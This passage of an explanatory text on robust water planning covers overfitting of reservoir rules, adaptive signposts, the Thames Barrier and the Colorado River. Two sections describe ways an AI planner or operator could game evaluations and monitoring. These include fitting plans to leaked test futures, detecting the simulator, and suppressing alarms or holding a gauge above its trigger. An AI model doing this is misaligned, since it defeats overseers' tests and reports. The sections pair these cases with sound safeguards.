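Overfitting is more worrying in real reservoirs, where it can cause floods. Taylor, Brodeur and colleagues (2024), in *Variability, Attributes, and Drivers of Optimal Forecast-Informed Reservoir Operating Policies*, tuned rules for 14 California reservoirs that must store water for the dry season and keep room for floods. Each rule had three adjustable numbers. Two set how much forecast risk of overfilling to tolerate, and the third set how far to raise the seasonal cap on storage. The search maximised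 storage and heavily penalised any day when releases exceeded what the levees downstream could safely carry.

When the rules were tuned on the whole record from 2013 to 2023, they increased average storage by 8.1% of capacity and never exceeded the safe release. The researchers then used *cross-validation*, leaving out one year at a time, tuning the rules on the others and testing them on the missing year. Average storage stayed within 2% of the earlier result at 13 of the 14 reservoirs. But three reservoirs exceeded the safe release on a total of 20 days, 19 of them in 2017, when one flood followed another.

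Overfitting was barely visible in average storage. The search had raised each rule's cap on storage as far as the floods in its tuning years allowed, so rules tuned without floods like those of 2017 left too little room for them. Taylor and colleagues found that limiting the cap, based on a comparison of floods in the tuning years with those of 1994 to 2013, removed all the unsafe releases and reduced average storage by only 4%. However, they devised this limit after seeing the failures and tested it on the same left-out years, so it still needs a test on other floods.

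How well a rule holds up also depends on which futures the search uses, and a small set can work better than a large one. Cohen, Zeff and Herman (2021), in *How do the properties of training scenarios influence the robustness*, divided 97 climate projections for northern California into 50 for tuning reservoir rules and 47 for testing them. For each projection, they calculated how much better the best possible rules would do than the current ones. Rules tuned on 13 projections where this gap was large beat rules tuned on 37 where it was small, even in wet test futures with a small gap, which were similar to some of the 37.

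Two features of the study may make the rules look better than they are. Before scoring the rules, the researchers dropped any that failed to beat current practice in every test projection, so the test projections partly determined which rules were scored. They also acknowledge that the 97 projections may not be independent, because some share a climate model or an emissions path. If so, the test would not reveal an error common to both halves.

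### Held-out futures and their price

The basic remedy is a *held-out ensemble*, a set of futures that the plan's designers never see. Testing plans on it takes much less computing than the search. Running the seven fixed schedules from Bartholomew and Kwakkel's 50-future search through 10,000 futures takes 70,000 model runs, less than half a percent of the 15 million the search used.

Holding back futures for testing weakens tuning more when there are few of them. Taylor and colleagues had about ten years of forecasts and few large floods. A rule tuned without the 2017 floods was unprepared for them, but including them in the tuning left no comparable flood for testing. Cross-validation uses every year for both tuning and testing, but it tests the tuning procedure rather than the rule an agency finally adopts, which is tuned on all the years.

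In their technical note *Bootstrap Aggregation and Cross-Validation Methods to Reduce Overfitting*, Brodeur, Herman and Steinschneider (2020) point out that searches for reservoir control rules overfit the particular order of floods and droughts in the record. To get more from the same data at Folsom Reservoir in California, they optimised 30 control rules, in the form of decision trees, on flows resampled from a reconstruction of the distant past. Choosing among the rules by their results on separate flows, and combining several rules into one, improved both water supply and flood protection on unseen sequences without extra computing. However, operators would have to follow the combined output of many trees, which is harder to check than a single tree.

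A held-out ensemble also becomes a less reliable test if the planner sees its scores and revises the plan, because the plan is then being fitted to those futures too. The example of the 12 details shows how quickly that can add nine points. Testing every submission on new futures prevents this but takes more computing. Twenty submissions, each tested on 1,000 new futures, require 20,000 model runs, or about two weeks on one computer at a minute per run.

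A planner who submits many plans can get one through by luck even if each is tested on fresh futures, so the reviewer also has to limit the number of submissions or raise the pass mark. Suppose the reviewer wants to reject plans that truly pass in only 88% of futures. A pass mark of 89.7% on 1,000 futures lets such a plan through 5% of the time. If the planner submits 20 of them, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. A pass mark of 90.9% brings that chance down to about 5%, but it would also reject a good plan that truly passes in 91% of futures nearly half the time. Testing on more futures makes both mistakes rarer.

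The reviewer can save model runs by telling the planner only "rejected" after each failed attempt and stopping at the first acceptance. The reviewer can then use one secret ensemble for all 20 attempts at the same pass mark. The planner could have written all 20 plans in advance, assuming each time that the earlier ones would fail, so it can't use the rejections to tune its plans to the ensemble. The reviewer can't reuse the ensemble this way after reporting a score or explaining a failure.

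RDM depends on explaining why plans fail, so planners need an open ensemble of futures that they can study as much as they like. They need a separate, sealed ensemble to decide whether to accept a plan. The Bureau of Reclamation's public web tool for the Colorado River uses an open ensemble. According to the Bureau's *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026), users had written 356 strategies of their own by November 2025 and could see how robust each one was. This is a good way to find ideas, but planners should confirm the best score among hundreds of strategies on futures that the tool has not shown.

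### Correcting the score and simplifying the plan

When no further runs are affordable, analysts can adjust the winner's score downward. Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, and *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, describes a similar approach in a paper that its author published a year after theirs. In a simple version, τ is the standard deviation of the plans' true pass shares and σ is the standard error of the scores. Then

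corrected score = average score + τ²/(τ² + σ²) × (score − average score)

For the town, the average score is 80% and σ is 4 points. If the plans' true scores also differ by about 4 points, the corrected score for a winner at 93% is 86.5%. If the true scores don't differ at all, the corrected score is 80%. The reviewer needs the rejected plans' scores to make this correction, so a planner who submits only the winner withholds information needed to judge it.

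The method in *Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation* (2017), written for choosing among machine-learning models, can also work on the table of plans and futures. The analyst draws futures from the table at random with replacement, which picks about 63% of them at least once, and finds the plan that does best on those. Selection hasn't inflated that plan's score on the other 37%, so repeating this many times and averaging those scores gives a fair estimate without more model runs. This works only if the plans were developed without using these futures. Otherwise, the left-out futures aren't an independent test.

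Analysts can also reduce overfitting by giving the search fewer numbers to adjust. Taylor and colleagues described their tolerance for flood risk with a straight line, partly to avoid overfitting. A line takes two numbers, while an earlier study of another reservoir had used 14. Cohen and colleagues' rules had 34 adjustable numbers. Tuning that many would take more than 6,000 futures under Campi and Garatti's formula from the section on choosing futures, compared with 1,146 for tuning one number with the same confidence. Control rules generally don't meet the formula's convexity condition, so this is only a rough indication.

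Simple rules sometimes outperform complex ones. *Comparative analysis of machine learning methods for active flow control* (2022) reports a test of controllers for a flowing fluid from 100 random starting conditions. A linear controller performed better and more consistently than a neural network trained for the same number of episodes. More flexible controllers were more prone to overfitting and needed a wider range of training conditions. The comparison covers only one fairly simple problem, though, and a rule can be too simple. A fixed cap on storage can't overfit the forecasts, but it wastes water that a rule using forecasts could have kept.

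### When the planner is an AI system

An evolutionary algorithm overfits by accident, since it receives only the scores from the test. An AI planner is a stronger optimiser because it can also read and reason. If it finds the file of test futures, or the random seed that generates them, it can write a plan for exactly those futures. A detailed enough control rule could hide this, for example by identifying a future from its first three years of rainfall and then following a schedule made for it. The planner might also affect the scoring if it helped write the simulator or set the pass mark. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has found capable models exploiting the way a test is scored instead of doing the task.

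The reviewer therefore needs to separate the planner from the test more strictly than with an engineer's plan. The planner should submit a finished plan before anyone draws the sealed futures, and the test should run on a computer that the planner can't reach. The plan should be a short rule that people can read and that uses only quantities the town will measure. Otherwise, a plan written as a program could detect that it is in the simulator, perhaps because the reservoir always starts exactly half full there, and behave well only in that case.

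A planner that cannot see the individual futures can still learn how they are made. Suppose the generator never produces a drought longer than 12 years. A planner that has studied the open ensemble can learn this and store just enough water for 12. The plan will then pass on every new future from the same generator, however many the reviewer draws and however well they are hidden. The reviewer therefore needs to build the sealed ensemble from a source that the planner has not seen. The Bureau of Reclamation's 400 sequences came from five sources, and a reviewer with a similar set could keep one back, such as the reconstructed drought of 1576–1600.

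## Plans that adapt, and the signs to watch

A plan that passes a sealed ensemble has done well in thousands of simulated futures, but the town will live through only one, and over the years it can learn which kind that is. An *adaptive plan* states in advance what people will monitor and how they will change course in response. A *signpost* is a quantity they monitor to learn whether one of the plan's assumptions is failing, and a *trigger* is the value at which they start a prepared action. For the staged recycling plant in the section on scoring, the signpost was demand.

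### Reading a plan for its assumptions

Before choosing signposts, planners have to know what their plan depends on. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, set out the method that RAND devised for the US Army. It starts from an existing plan and tries to make it sturdier. Suppose the town has written this plan for the next 20 years:

> The town will repair its leaking pipes. In dry summers it will pump more from its wells and buy water from the city upstream. Connection fees from new houses will pay for the work. The town will not build a recycling plant.

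Step 1 is to list the plan's assumptions, the claims about the future that it rests on. Few plans state them all. Dewar and colleagues suggest looking for sentences that express a choice and asking what would have to be true for it to make sense. For example, deciding against a recycling plant makes sense only if the wells and the city can cover every dry summer. They found 23 assumptions in a draft of the Army's future doctrine, eight of them unstated. Of the examples they printed, they thought only the unstated ones were arguably important.

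An important assumption is one that, if false, would require planners to change the plan significantly. Dewar's 2002 book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, uses the term *load-bearing* for such assumptions.

Step 2 is to identify the vulnerable assumptions, which are those that some plausible event could make fail before the plan ends. For the Army, the researchers asked 16 experts to imagine waking from a 30-year sleep. Each could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world before guessing what the Army now did. Their questions showed which changes they thought possible, such as whether projectile weapons still dominated the battlefield. Dewar and colleagues think outsiders may be better than insiders at this step, and warn against discarding unlikely events too early. The Army had long assumed it would keep large forces in Europe, and few people would have picked the disappearance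 of the Soviet threat as the most likely reason for that to change.

| The town's assumption | Load-bearing? | Vulnerable within 20 years? |
|---|---|---|
| The aquifer refills between droughts | Yes | Yes, if farmers pump more or winters get drier |
| The city will sell water in dry summers | Yes | Yes, the same drought could leave the city short |
| New houses will bring in enough fees | Yes | Yes, if building slows |
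| Repaired pipes leak less | Yes | No |
| The town will keep its own council | No, a merged council would need the same work | Yes |

The top three assumptions are both load-bearing and vulnerable, so the planners address each of them in the remaining steps. In step 3, they define signposts. In step 4, they define *shaping actions*, which try to keep an assumption from failing, or to make it fail if that would be welcome. In step 5, they define *hedging actions*, which prepare for the failure. To find hedging actions, they imagine that the assumption has already failed and work out what they would wish they had done.

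| Assumption | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedging action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aquifer refills | Water level in test wells each spring | Pay farmers to pump less | Buy a site for a recycling plant |
| The city will sell | The city's peak demand as a share of its supply | Sign a contract that guarantees a minimum in droughts | Agree terms with another supplier |
| Houses bring in fees | Building permits per year | Speed up permits | Arrange a loan |

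Scenario discovery can also supply signposts, because the limits of a failure box are quantities worth monitoring. But it can find only conditions that the simulator can vary. In the example from the section on simulators, an AI system built the same mistaken belief about the aquifer into its plan and its simulator, so no number of runs could expose it. A reader who lists the plan's assumptions might catch it. No one can be sure the list is complete, though, and Dewar and colleagues expect planners to find more assumptions each time they repeat the exercise.

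They also require a signpost to be an unambiguous and genuine indication of change. Suppose the Army's plan depends on the United States, not the United Nations, acting as the world's policeman. One UN intervention would not show that this had changed, and it is hard to say how many would.

In Dewar and colleagues' most striking example, taken from a book by the strategist Peter Schwartz, the oil company Shell was considering a multibillion-dollar platform for the Troll gas field that would be profitable only if gas prices held up. European countries had informally agreed to leave no more than 35% of their market to the Soviet Union, and a political thaw could end that limit and bring in cheap Soviet gas. Shell's planners therefore named the people who might lead a thaw, among them Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985 Gorbachev brought Aganbegyan to Moscow as his chief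 economic adviser. The story is limited evidence for signposts, since people tell it because this one worked, and Dewar and colleagues could only presume that Shell then acted as it had planned.

### Tipping points and pathways

Assumption-Based Planning prepares for single failures, but over 50 years a town may need several projects in a row, each of which eventually stops being enough. *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways (DAPP)* (Haasnoot, Warren and Kwakkel, 2019) defines an *adaptation tipping point* as the conditions under which an action no longer meets its objective. In this invented example, the town has three options.

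| Option | Enough until demand reaches | Year, if demand grows 5% a year | Year, if demand grows in a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair leaks | 130 | 5 | 5 |
| Add a recycling plant | 260 | 20 | 25 |
| Add a dam | 450 | 31 | 56 |

The years come from the two demand curves in the section on model structure. The people who drew those curves could not agree about the distant future, but they can still agree on the second column because it depends on pipes and pumps, not on a forecast. This is the main advantage of tipping points under deep uncertainty.

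Planners draw the options like a metro map. Each action is a line that ends at its tipping point, and stations show where the town can change to another line. The town could go from repairs to the plant and then the dam, or straight from repairs to the dam. If houses fill the valley where the dam would go, the town loses that option, so reserving the valley is a sensible early step even if the town never builds the dam.

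The trigger for each change has to allow for building time. If the dam takes ten years, the town must start it ten years before demand reaches 260. If demand grows 5% a year, it will be 260/1.05^10, or about 160, at that point. On the straight line, it will be 260 − 63, or 197. If the town waits until demand reaches 197 and growth is 5%, it will be short of water for about four years. If it starts at 160 and demand follows the straight line, the dam will be finished about six years early.

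Both curves reach 160 around year ten, when meter readings can't yet distinguish them. The town can still avoid much of the waste if it spends the early years of the project on surveys and permits. By year 14 the curves are 5% apart, which meters accurate to 3% can detect. If demand is following the straight line, the town can pause before it pours any concrete and resume around year 19.

### The Thames Barrier

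The Environment Agency, which manages flood defences in England, adopted this kind of planning for London in its Thames Estuary 2100 plan, published in 2012. The plan was the first British flood strategy with climate adaptation at its core, according to the University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade* (2021). The agency tracks ten indicators, including sea level, river flows and the number of people in the floodplain. It checks them every five years and reviews the whole plan every ten, according to its *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016).

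The most expensive decision concerns the Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates that closes against high tides. Engineers need time between closures for maintenance, and Brand and Haigh put the limit at an average of 50 closures a year. They describe a tool that projects how the number of closures will grow by simulating many combinations of sea-level rise, tides, storm surges and river flow.

The first full review, which the agency summarises in *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*, brought forward the deadline for raising the defences upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050, and the deadline for choosing the barrier's successor from 2050 to 2040. The successor still had to be working by 2070. The agency had previously favoured two options, upgrading the barrier or building a new one at Long Reach, but found that the costs and benefits of all the options had become more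 similar, so it kept them all open.

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that the barrier might not last until 2070, that its gates were closing more often than the agency had expected, and that 50 closures a year were likely by 2035. The Greenwich Wire (2026) reported that officials had told ministers the barrier *may* need replacing between 2050 and 2060, while the IET's *Thames Barrier may need £20bn replacement decades earlier than predicted* reported that officials told the newspaper it *will* need replacing then. The agency had published a summary of its latest monitoring review (2026) earlier that month, and said it was assessing its options.

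A new barrier could take up to 30 years to build, and the existing one opened 31 years after the 1953 flood that prompted it. The current deadline for the decision, 2040, allows 30 years for construction before a new barrier is needed in 2070. If the reports are right that it will be needed between 2050 and 2060, and construction does take 30 years, the deadline falls between 2020 and 2030, so it has either passed or is less than four years away. A trigger set at the limit of 50 closures would not help, because it would go off in about 2035 and the new barrier would open in about 2065.

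Quicker measures can give the agency more time. Higher walls upstream would let the agency leave the gates open on more high tides. The agency also plans to stop closing the barrier for smaller river floods from a set date, according to *What needs to be done across the estuary*.

### The Dutch Delta Programme

The Netherlands reviews its national plan for flood safety and fresh water, the Delta Programme, every six years. The second review, published in September 2026, found that continuing on the present course was not an option (Deltaprogramma, 2026). The review followed a summer drought in which the government declared a water shortage and the Rhine fell to its lowest level in 80 years (DutchNews.nl, 2026).

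The resulting programme for 2027 keeps later options open. The government is to reserve space along all major waters for future dike works and prepare in time for the end of the storm surge barriers' lives, which it expects in the second half of the century. Co Verdaas, the commissioner in charge, also wants the country to double its yearly spending on water to about €22 billion, according to IamExpat's *22bn euros is bare minimum for Dutch flood safety, report warns*.

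Even when a review updates the strategy on schedule, the work can fall behind. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Implementation of freshwater measures delayed* (2026) covers the programme's freshwater projects for 2015 to 2021. Nearly three quarters of those examined ran late, and the average delay for the main water system was three years. Planners who base triggers on the official construction time will therefore tend to set them too late. If the town's ten-year dam took 13 years, its trigger would have to fall from 160 to about 138. The auditors found in *Concerns about Freshwater* (2026) that projects often kept to schedule when the minister helped to pay and regional authorities joined early.

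### How much an alarm is worth

Even with the right lead time, a signpost can be wrong. Suppose the town runs its monitoring rule through 1,000 futures and needs the dam in 200 of them. The alarm goes off in 80% of those 200 futures and in 10% of the other 800. That makes 160 correct alarms and 80 false ones, so two in three alarms are correct. Of the 760 futures with no alarm, the town needs the dam in 40, or about 5%.

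The two-thirds figure depends on the share of bad futures in the ensemble, but people who assume a different share can still use the alarm. It is eight times as likely in a bad future as in a good one, so it multiplies anyone's odds of a bad future by eight. A councillor who thought the chance of a bad future was 5% should raise it to 30% after the alarm, and one who thought it was 50% should raise it to 89%. They would still disagree about the chance, but they might now agree on what to do. If the chance is two in three, building is the better bet when the losses it prevents in a bad future are more than half of what it wastes in a good one.

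These rates don't measure timing. If the dam takes ten years to build and the alarm comes six years before the water runs out, the town is short of water for four years. Suppose only 60 of the 160 correct alarms come at least ten years ahead. The signpost then gives enough warning in 30% of bad futures instead of 80%. Analysts can calculate this figure by recording the year of the alarm and the year the town needs the dam for every future in the ensemble.

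A more accurate alarm usually comes later. Suppose a river's flow varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 20%, and that in bad futures its long-term average has already fallen by 15%. The town raises the alarm when the average flow of recent years is more than 10% below normal. If each year's flow is independent of the others, the errors are as follows.

| Years averaged | False alarms in good futures | Missed alarms in bad futures |
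|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13% | 29% |
| 10 | 6% | 21% |
| 20 | 1% | 13% |
| 30 | 0.3% | 9% |

Collecting 20 years of readings and then building for ten would mean a 30-year wait for water. Averaging only five years of readings is faster, but the town would make four separate checks over 20 years, and at least one would give a false alarm in 43% of good futures. Real droughts also come in runs, which makes a short average even less reliable. A town in this position should probably use the early alarm to start only cheap steps, such as surveys, and wait for better evidence before starting expensive ones.

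Some failures are too rare to show up in a record. By law, the Maeslant barrier near Rotterdam may fail no more than once in 100 closures. If its true failure rate had risen to one in 20, there would still be a 60% chance that ten closures in a row would succeed. Engineers therefore have to inspect software, power supplies and machinery. An adviser told EenVandaag that such checks in 2025 showed that two of the six Dutch storm surge barriers did not meet the legal standard, but that there had been many improvements since (*Onderhoud stormvloedkeringen loopt achter en dat leidt tot zorgen*).

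### Clear warnings that do no good

An operator's own decisions can change an indicator. The Thames Barrier closes more often than its designers intended, partly because the Environment Agency also began using it against river floods, according to the agency's *West London Communities Information Page*. When the agency stops closing it for smaller river floods, closures will fall even though the sea is still rising. That is a sensible way to make the barrier last longer, but anyone using closures to measure sea-level rise would be misled. The agency also tracks sea level itself, which it can't influence.

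People may also distort a signpost on purpose. Dewar and colleagues mention a military opponent who sends false messages and a buyer who insists that an offer is final. They prefer signposts that are hard to fake. In the town's plan, the city upstream might understate its demand to win a contract. The town could watch the level of the city's reservoir instead, which anyone can see from the road.

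Signposts suit decisions that people can revise, but some steps can't be undone. Once houses fill the valley, the town has nowhere to put the dam, however closely it monitors demand. Before an irreversible step, the council needs a separate review of which later options the step would remove.

Finally, a trigger works better if the plan also names who must decide, by what date, and with what money. *Funding Thames Estuary 2100* reports that the Environment Agency promised in its 2023 plan to produce a strategy by 2025 for closing the gap between government money and expected costs, including a way to pay for a new barrier. The new barrier would cost at least £20 billion, and a minister who approves it will have left office long before it opens.

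### When an AI system carries out the plan

An AI system could run the town's pumps, buy its water and send the council a monthly report on the signposts. The council would then depend on the same system for the work and for evidence of how it is going.

Missing alarms would be hard to notice. Suppose the system, through error or intent, leaves out 30% of the alarms it should report, in good and bad futures alike. In the example above, the council would then receive 112 correct alarms and 56 false ones, so an alarm would still be right two times in three. A council that checked only the alarms it received would find nothing wrong. But 88 of the 832 futures with no alarm would now be bad, raising the risk of a bad future when no alarm is reported from 5% to nearly 11%.

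The system could also keep a signpost from being triggered without reporting anything false. If the trigger is a reservoir falling to 40% full, a system with the goal of avoiding alarms might hold the level at 41% by pumping more from the wells. Every reading would be accurate while the aquifer was being drained. Signposts therefore need to cover the places a problem could move to, as well as the place where people expect it.

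Even an honest system can mislead the council. If it estimates the aquifer's level from a model that wrongly assumes the aquifer refills in five years, it will report a recovery that hasn't happened. The town needs direct measurements from instruments that the system can't alter. Dewar and colleagues advised that people outside the planners' organisation should monitor some signposts, such as foreign technology in the Army's case. For the town, a hydrologist who reports to the council could measure wells on randomly chosen days. If the system misreports one reading in ten and can't predict which readings the hydrologist will check, 30 checks have a 96% chance of catching at least one false reading.

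The council should also write the triggers down as numbers before the system starts work, and treat a late or missing report as an alarm. Staff must be able to carry out the prepared action without the system, so they need valves they can turn by hand and a contract with another supplier that they can activate themselves.

The other difference is speed. The Environment Agency can review its plan every ten years because a barrier takes decades to build. An AI system with authority to sign contracts could commit the town to 20 years of imports in a morning, before anyone has checked the signposts. The council would have to approve such commitments itself and limit how much the system can do between checks.

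## Use in water, coastal and infrastructure planning

The Colorado River supplies about 40 million people, and its two main reservoirs, Lake Powell and Lake Mead, have been shrinking since 2000. Unlike the Thames and Dutch plans, which protect a whole population from flooding, rules for the Colorado decide which users go without water. The US Bureau of Reclamation, which runs the dams, has used deep-uncertainty methods there twice, in a 2012 study and in setting reservoir rules for the years after 2026.

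### From a study to a decision

The 2012 *Colorado River Basin Water Supply and Demand Study* projected a typical gap between supply and demand of 3.2 million acre-feet a year by 2060 (an acre-foot is about 326,000 gallons). RAND's analysts ran the Bureau of Reclamation's river model in about 24,000 futures and then looked for the conditions that led to failures. *Adapting to a Changing Colorado River* (Groves, Fischbach and colleagues, 2013) reported that Lake Mead was likely to fall below 1,000 feet above sea level if the river's long-term flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year and its driest eight years averaged less than 13 million. The average since 1906 is 14.6 million, so a slightly dry version of the past was enough to make this likely.

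The study also compared packages of measures such as conservation and water reuse, but the Bureau of Reclamation adopted none of them. The agency next used the methods when the 2007 reservoir rules were about to expire, this time to inform a decision. In *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026), the executive summary of its final environmental impact statement, the agency states that the probabilistic projections in earlier planning had not conveyed the real risks and had contributed to insufficient protection against the drought. The agency had paid for research into better long-range forecasts since 2004, with limited gains.

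US law requires an agency to compare several alternatives, including one called No Action, before a major decision of this kind. The agency published a draft comparison in January 2026 and the final one on 31 July. Each alternative specifies how much water Lake Powell releases downstream to Lake Mead and how much deliveries from Lake Mead fall in dry times. The Lower Basin states (Arizona, California and Nevada) depend on those deliveries, while the Upper Basin states (Colorado, New Mexico, Utah and Wyoming) take their water upstream.

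| Alternative | Yearly release from Lake Powell (million acre-feet) | Largest yearly cut downstream (million acre-feet) | Futures in which Powell stays above 3,500 feet | Futures in which Mead stays above 975 feet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Action | Usually 8.23 | 0.6 | 4% | 32% |
| Basic Coordination | 7.0–9.5 | 1.48 | 19% | 62% |
| Supply Driven | 4.7–12.0 | 2.1 | 35% | 69% or 81% |
| Enhanced Coordination | 4.7–10.8 | 3.0 | 81% | 74% |
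| Maximum Operational Flexibility | 5.0–11.0 | 4.0 | 94% | 77% |
| Preferred | 5.0–12.0 | 3.6 | 58% | 72% |

The cuts include assumed reductions to Mexico. The Preferred Alternative, which the agency added only in the final statement, is a framework for making rules every two years, so the figures describe a version the agency wrote for the simulator.

For the draft, the agency ran each of its 400 flow sequences from three starting levels of storage, which makes 1,200 futures. The final statement reports on 400 futures, one for each sequence. Official documents therefore give different figures, both of them correct. RiverWare (2026), whose software runs the river model, gives 400 flow sequences for each alternative, while the USGS's *Modeled dissolved oxygen and water temperature in the Colorado River* (2026) gives 1,200 futures.

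Both lake levels in the table include a safety margin. Below 3,490 feet, Glen Canyon Dam, which holds back Lake Powell, cannot generate power or reliably pass enough water downstream. Hoover Dam, which holds back Lake Mead, stops generating power at 950 feet. At 895 feet, known as *dead pool*, Lake Mead can barely release water. The agency measures robustness with the domain criterion from the section on scoring, which is the share of futures in which a plan meets a threshold. To meet the threshold, a lake had to stay above its level in the table in every month from 2027 to 2039.

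### What the runs showed

The alternatives with the deepest cuts generally protected the reservoirs best. The Preferred Alternative kept Lake Powell above its margin in 58% of futures, compared with 81% for Enhanced Coordination. The scores showed the tradeoffs, but the agency decided how to balance them. It chose the Preferred Alternative because that plan imposed smaller average cuts on the Lower Basin and released more water from Lake Powell.

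Some of the differences come from assumptions about how water users behave. Supply Driven has two figures for Lake Mead because the agency tried two ways of sharing the same cuts, by legal seniority and in proportion. The sharing rule affects how much conserved water the agency assumes users will leave in the lake, and this changed the result by 12 percentage points, nearly as much as the difference between Basic Coordination and Maximum Operational Flexibility.

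The agency also reported results separately for four bands of average flow over the next ten years, from 12–13 million acre-feet, which matches the recent past, down to less than 10 million, which it called *critically dry*. This partly addresses the problem of hidden likelihoods in an ensemble, because a reader who expects the next decade to resemble the last can look at the first band, regardless of how many dry sequences the agency included.

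No alternative does well in critically dry futures. Lake Powell stays above 3,500 feet in 87% of months under Maximum Operational Flexibility, 72% under Enhanced Coordination, 62% under the Preferred Alternative, 35% under Supply Driven and 20% under Basic Coordination. Even under the three most protective alternatives, Lake Mead is below 975 feet in 49% to 59% of months. The agency concludes that even large and unprecedented cuts may not be enough to stabilise the reservoirs then.

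The agency used PRIM, the peeling algorithm from the section on scenario discovery, for the vulnerability analysis, but in the draft it limited the algorithm to one flow statistic at a time. This rules out the combinations of conditions that scenario discovery is good at finding, but it gives each alternative one number that negotiators can compare with the historical record. The final statement's thresholds, in average flow from 2027 to 2036, are as follows.

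| Alternative | Powell likely to fall below 3,500 feet at or under | Mead likely to fall below 975 feet at or under |
|---|---|---|
| No Action | 19.6 million acre-feet | 14.5 |
| Supply Driven | 12.5 | 11.1 or 9.7 |
| Basic Coordination | 11.9 | 11.3 |
| Preferred | 10.1 | 10.0 |
| Enhanced Coordination | 9.3 | 9.7 |
| Maximum Operational Flexibility | 8.1 | 10.0 |

Flow averaged 11.8 million acre-feet in the driest decade on record, 2012 to 2021. The agency calls the Preferred Alternative "reasonably unlikely" to fail in the next decade because failure would require flow about 15% lower than that. It adds that 2017–2026 will probably become the driest decade on record, at about 11.5 million, based on estimates for 2026.

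I don't think we can rely that heavily on the 10.1 figure. According to the agency's own table, the Preferred Alternative lets Lake Powell drop below 3,500 feet at some point by 2039 in 42% of futures. Only a little over a quarter of the 400 sequences average less than 12.4 million, so well under a quarter can be as dry as 10.1 million. Most of the failures must therefore happen in futures wetter than the threshold. The two calculations cover slightly different periods, but three extra years are unlikely to explain a gap this wide.

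The threshold marks flows at which the plan is likely to fail, but the plan can also fail at flows above it. A few dry years early on would be enough, even if the ten-year average stayed above the threshold, because Lake Powell is starting close to the level that counts as failure. In August 2026, KANW's *Feds to impose new cuts on lower Colorado River states* reported that, without a major turnaround in the weather, the lake would probably fall too low to generate power by the next spring.

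### Strategies from a computer

Reservoir rules suit the many-objective search described in the section on overfitting because an analyst can write a rule as a few numbers, such as the lake levels at which cuts begin and the size of each cut. The agency funded such research, including Alexander's University of Colorado master's thesis, *Searching for a Robust Operation of Lake Mead* (2018).

In November 2023 the agency opened a public website, built with the company Virga Labs, where people could explore such rules. It came loaded with hundreds of strategies for cuts and releases. The agency does not explain in its account of the tool how these were produced, but they probably came from a search like the one above. Users could also build their own strategies, which the river model then ran in thousands of futures. They set requirements, for instance that Lake Powell should stay above a given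 level in a given share of months, and the website calculated how often each strategy met them and which flows made it fail.

By November 2025, 791 people had registered on the website. Users had entered more than 500 strategies by the time it closed in March 2026, according to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Description of Alternatives* (2026). These strategies did not count as formal comments on the plan, but the bureau drew on them. The website played a major part in shaping the cuts and releases in the Maximum Operational Flexibility alternative, which began as a proposal from conservation groups. Staff from the National Park Service and the Fish and Wildlife Service used it with the bureau to set the goals behind the Enhanced Coordination alternative.

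This is a fairly rare case of people without modelling skills judging large numbers of computer-tested plans. The task was easier than judging plans from an AI system would be, because the strategies were short rules in terms that water managers already used, the parties had relied on the simulator for years, and nobody had reason to think the software was trying to get a particular rule approved. The agency also ran six training webinars before the site opened.

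Neither of the two alternatives that the website influenced became the final plan. After the states failed to agree, the agency wrote the final plan itself, using some ideas from their proposals.

### The decision and the lawsuit

The agency used modelling to screen the states' own proposals. The Upper and Lower Basin states submitted separate plans in 2024 and early 2025, and after preliminary runs the agency concluded that each lacked an appropriate basis for coordinating the two reservoirs. The states then discussed the idea behind Supply Driven through the summer of 2025 but never agreed on it. The agency had intended to set rules for about 20 years, but it instead chose a ten-year framework with wide limits and new rules every two years, citing the lack of consensus as a main reason.

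The agency needed new rules by 1 October 2026, the first day of the water year, because the 2007 rules were expiring. The U.S. Department of the Interior announced the decision on 21 August (*Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations*, 2026), and the framework took effect on time, according to ABC15's *Arizona joins lawsuit over Colorado River water cuts*.

Under the rules for 2027 and 2028, the Lower Basin states must cut their use by 1.25 million acre-feet a year and conserve at least 700,000 more. The National Law Review's *Interior’s Post-2026 Colorado River Operating Framework Draws Immediate Legal Challenge* (2026) gives the basic cuts as 27.1% for Arizona, 16.7% for Nevada and 10% for California. After 2028 the framework allows cuts of up to 3 million acre-feet, or 40% of the Lower Basin's normal supply. *Nevada sues Interior over cuts to 'already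 meager' Colorado River water allocation* (Heath, 2026) reports that Nevada could then lose up to 213,556 of its 300,000 acre-feet.

Nevada sued three days after the decision, claiming that the agency misapplied the laws governing the river, assessed the effects badly and failed to consider a reasonable range of alternatives. Arizona moved to join the suit in October, according to KJZZ's *Arizona moves to join Colorado River lawsuit alongside Nevada* (2026), and the operator of the canal that supplies Phoenix and Tucson followed within two weeks. The operator's general manager, Brenda Burman, says in KJZZ's *Arizona water agencies are in court over the Colorado River* (2026) that the plan "fails to adequately assess the devastation" to the economy, communities and the canal itself. The federal government has asked for more time to respond, according to ABC15's *Federal government seeks more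 time to respond to Arizona's Colorado River lawsuit*.

The objections were milder upstream. The four Upper Basin governors said that the framework was not a final solution but would let the river function while talks continued. Colorado's lead negotiator, Becky Mitchell, says in Colorado Politics' *New federal plan sets short-term rules for Colorado River management* (2026) that renegotiating every two years "would be incredibly difficult."

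These objections concern the levers in the XLRM table, not the 400 sequences or the algorithm. The Lower Basin's main complaint is that only its users face mandatory cuts, while the Upper Basin has a voluntary target of up to 200,000 acre-feet a year. The Upper Basin states answer that they already use less in years with little snow. The alternatives include Lower Basin cuts of up to 4 million acre-feet a year, but none specifies more than 350,000 acre-feet of Upper Basin conservation. The runs therefore could not show what a plan with large Upper Basin cuts would achieve.

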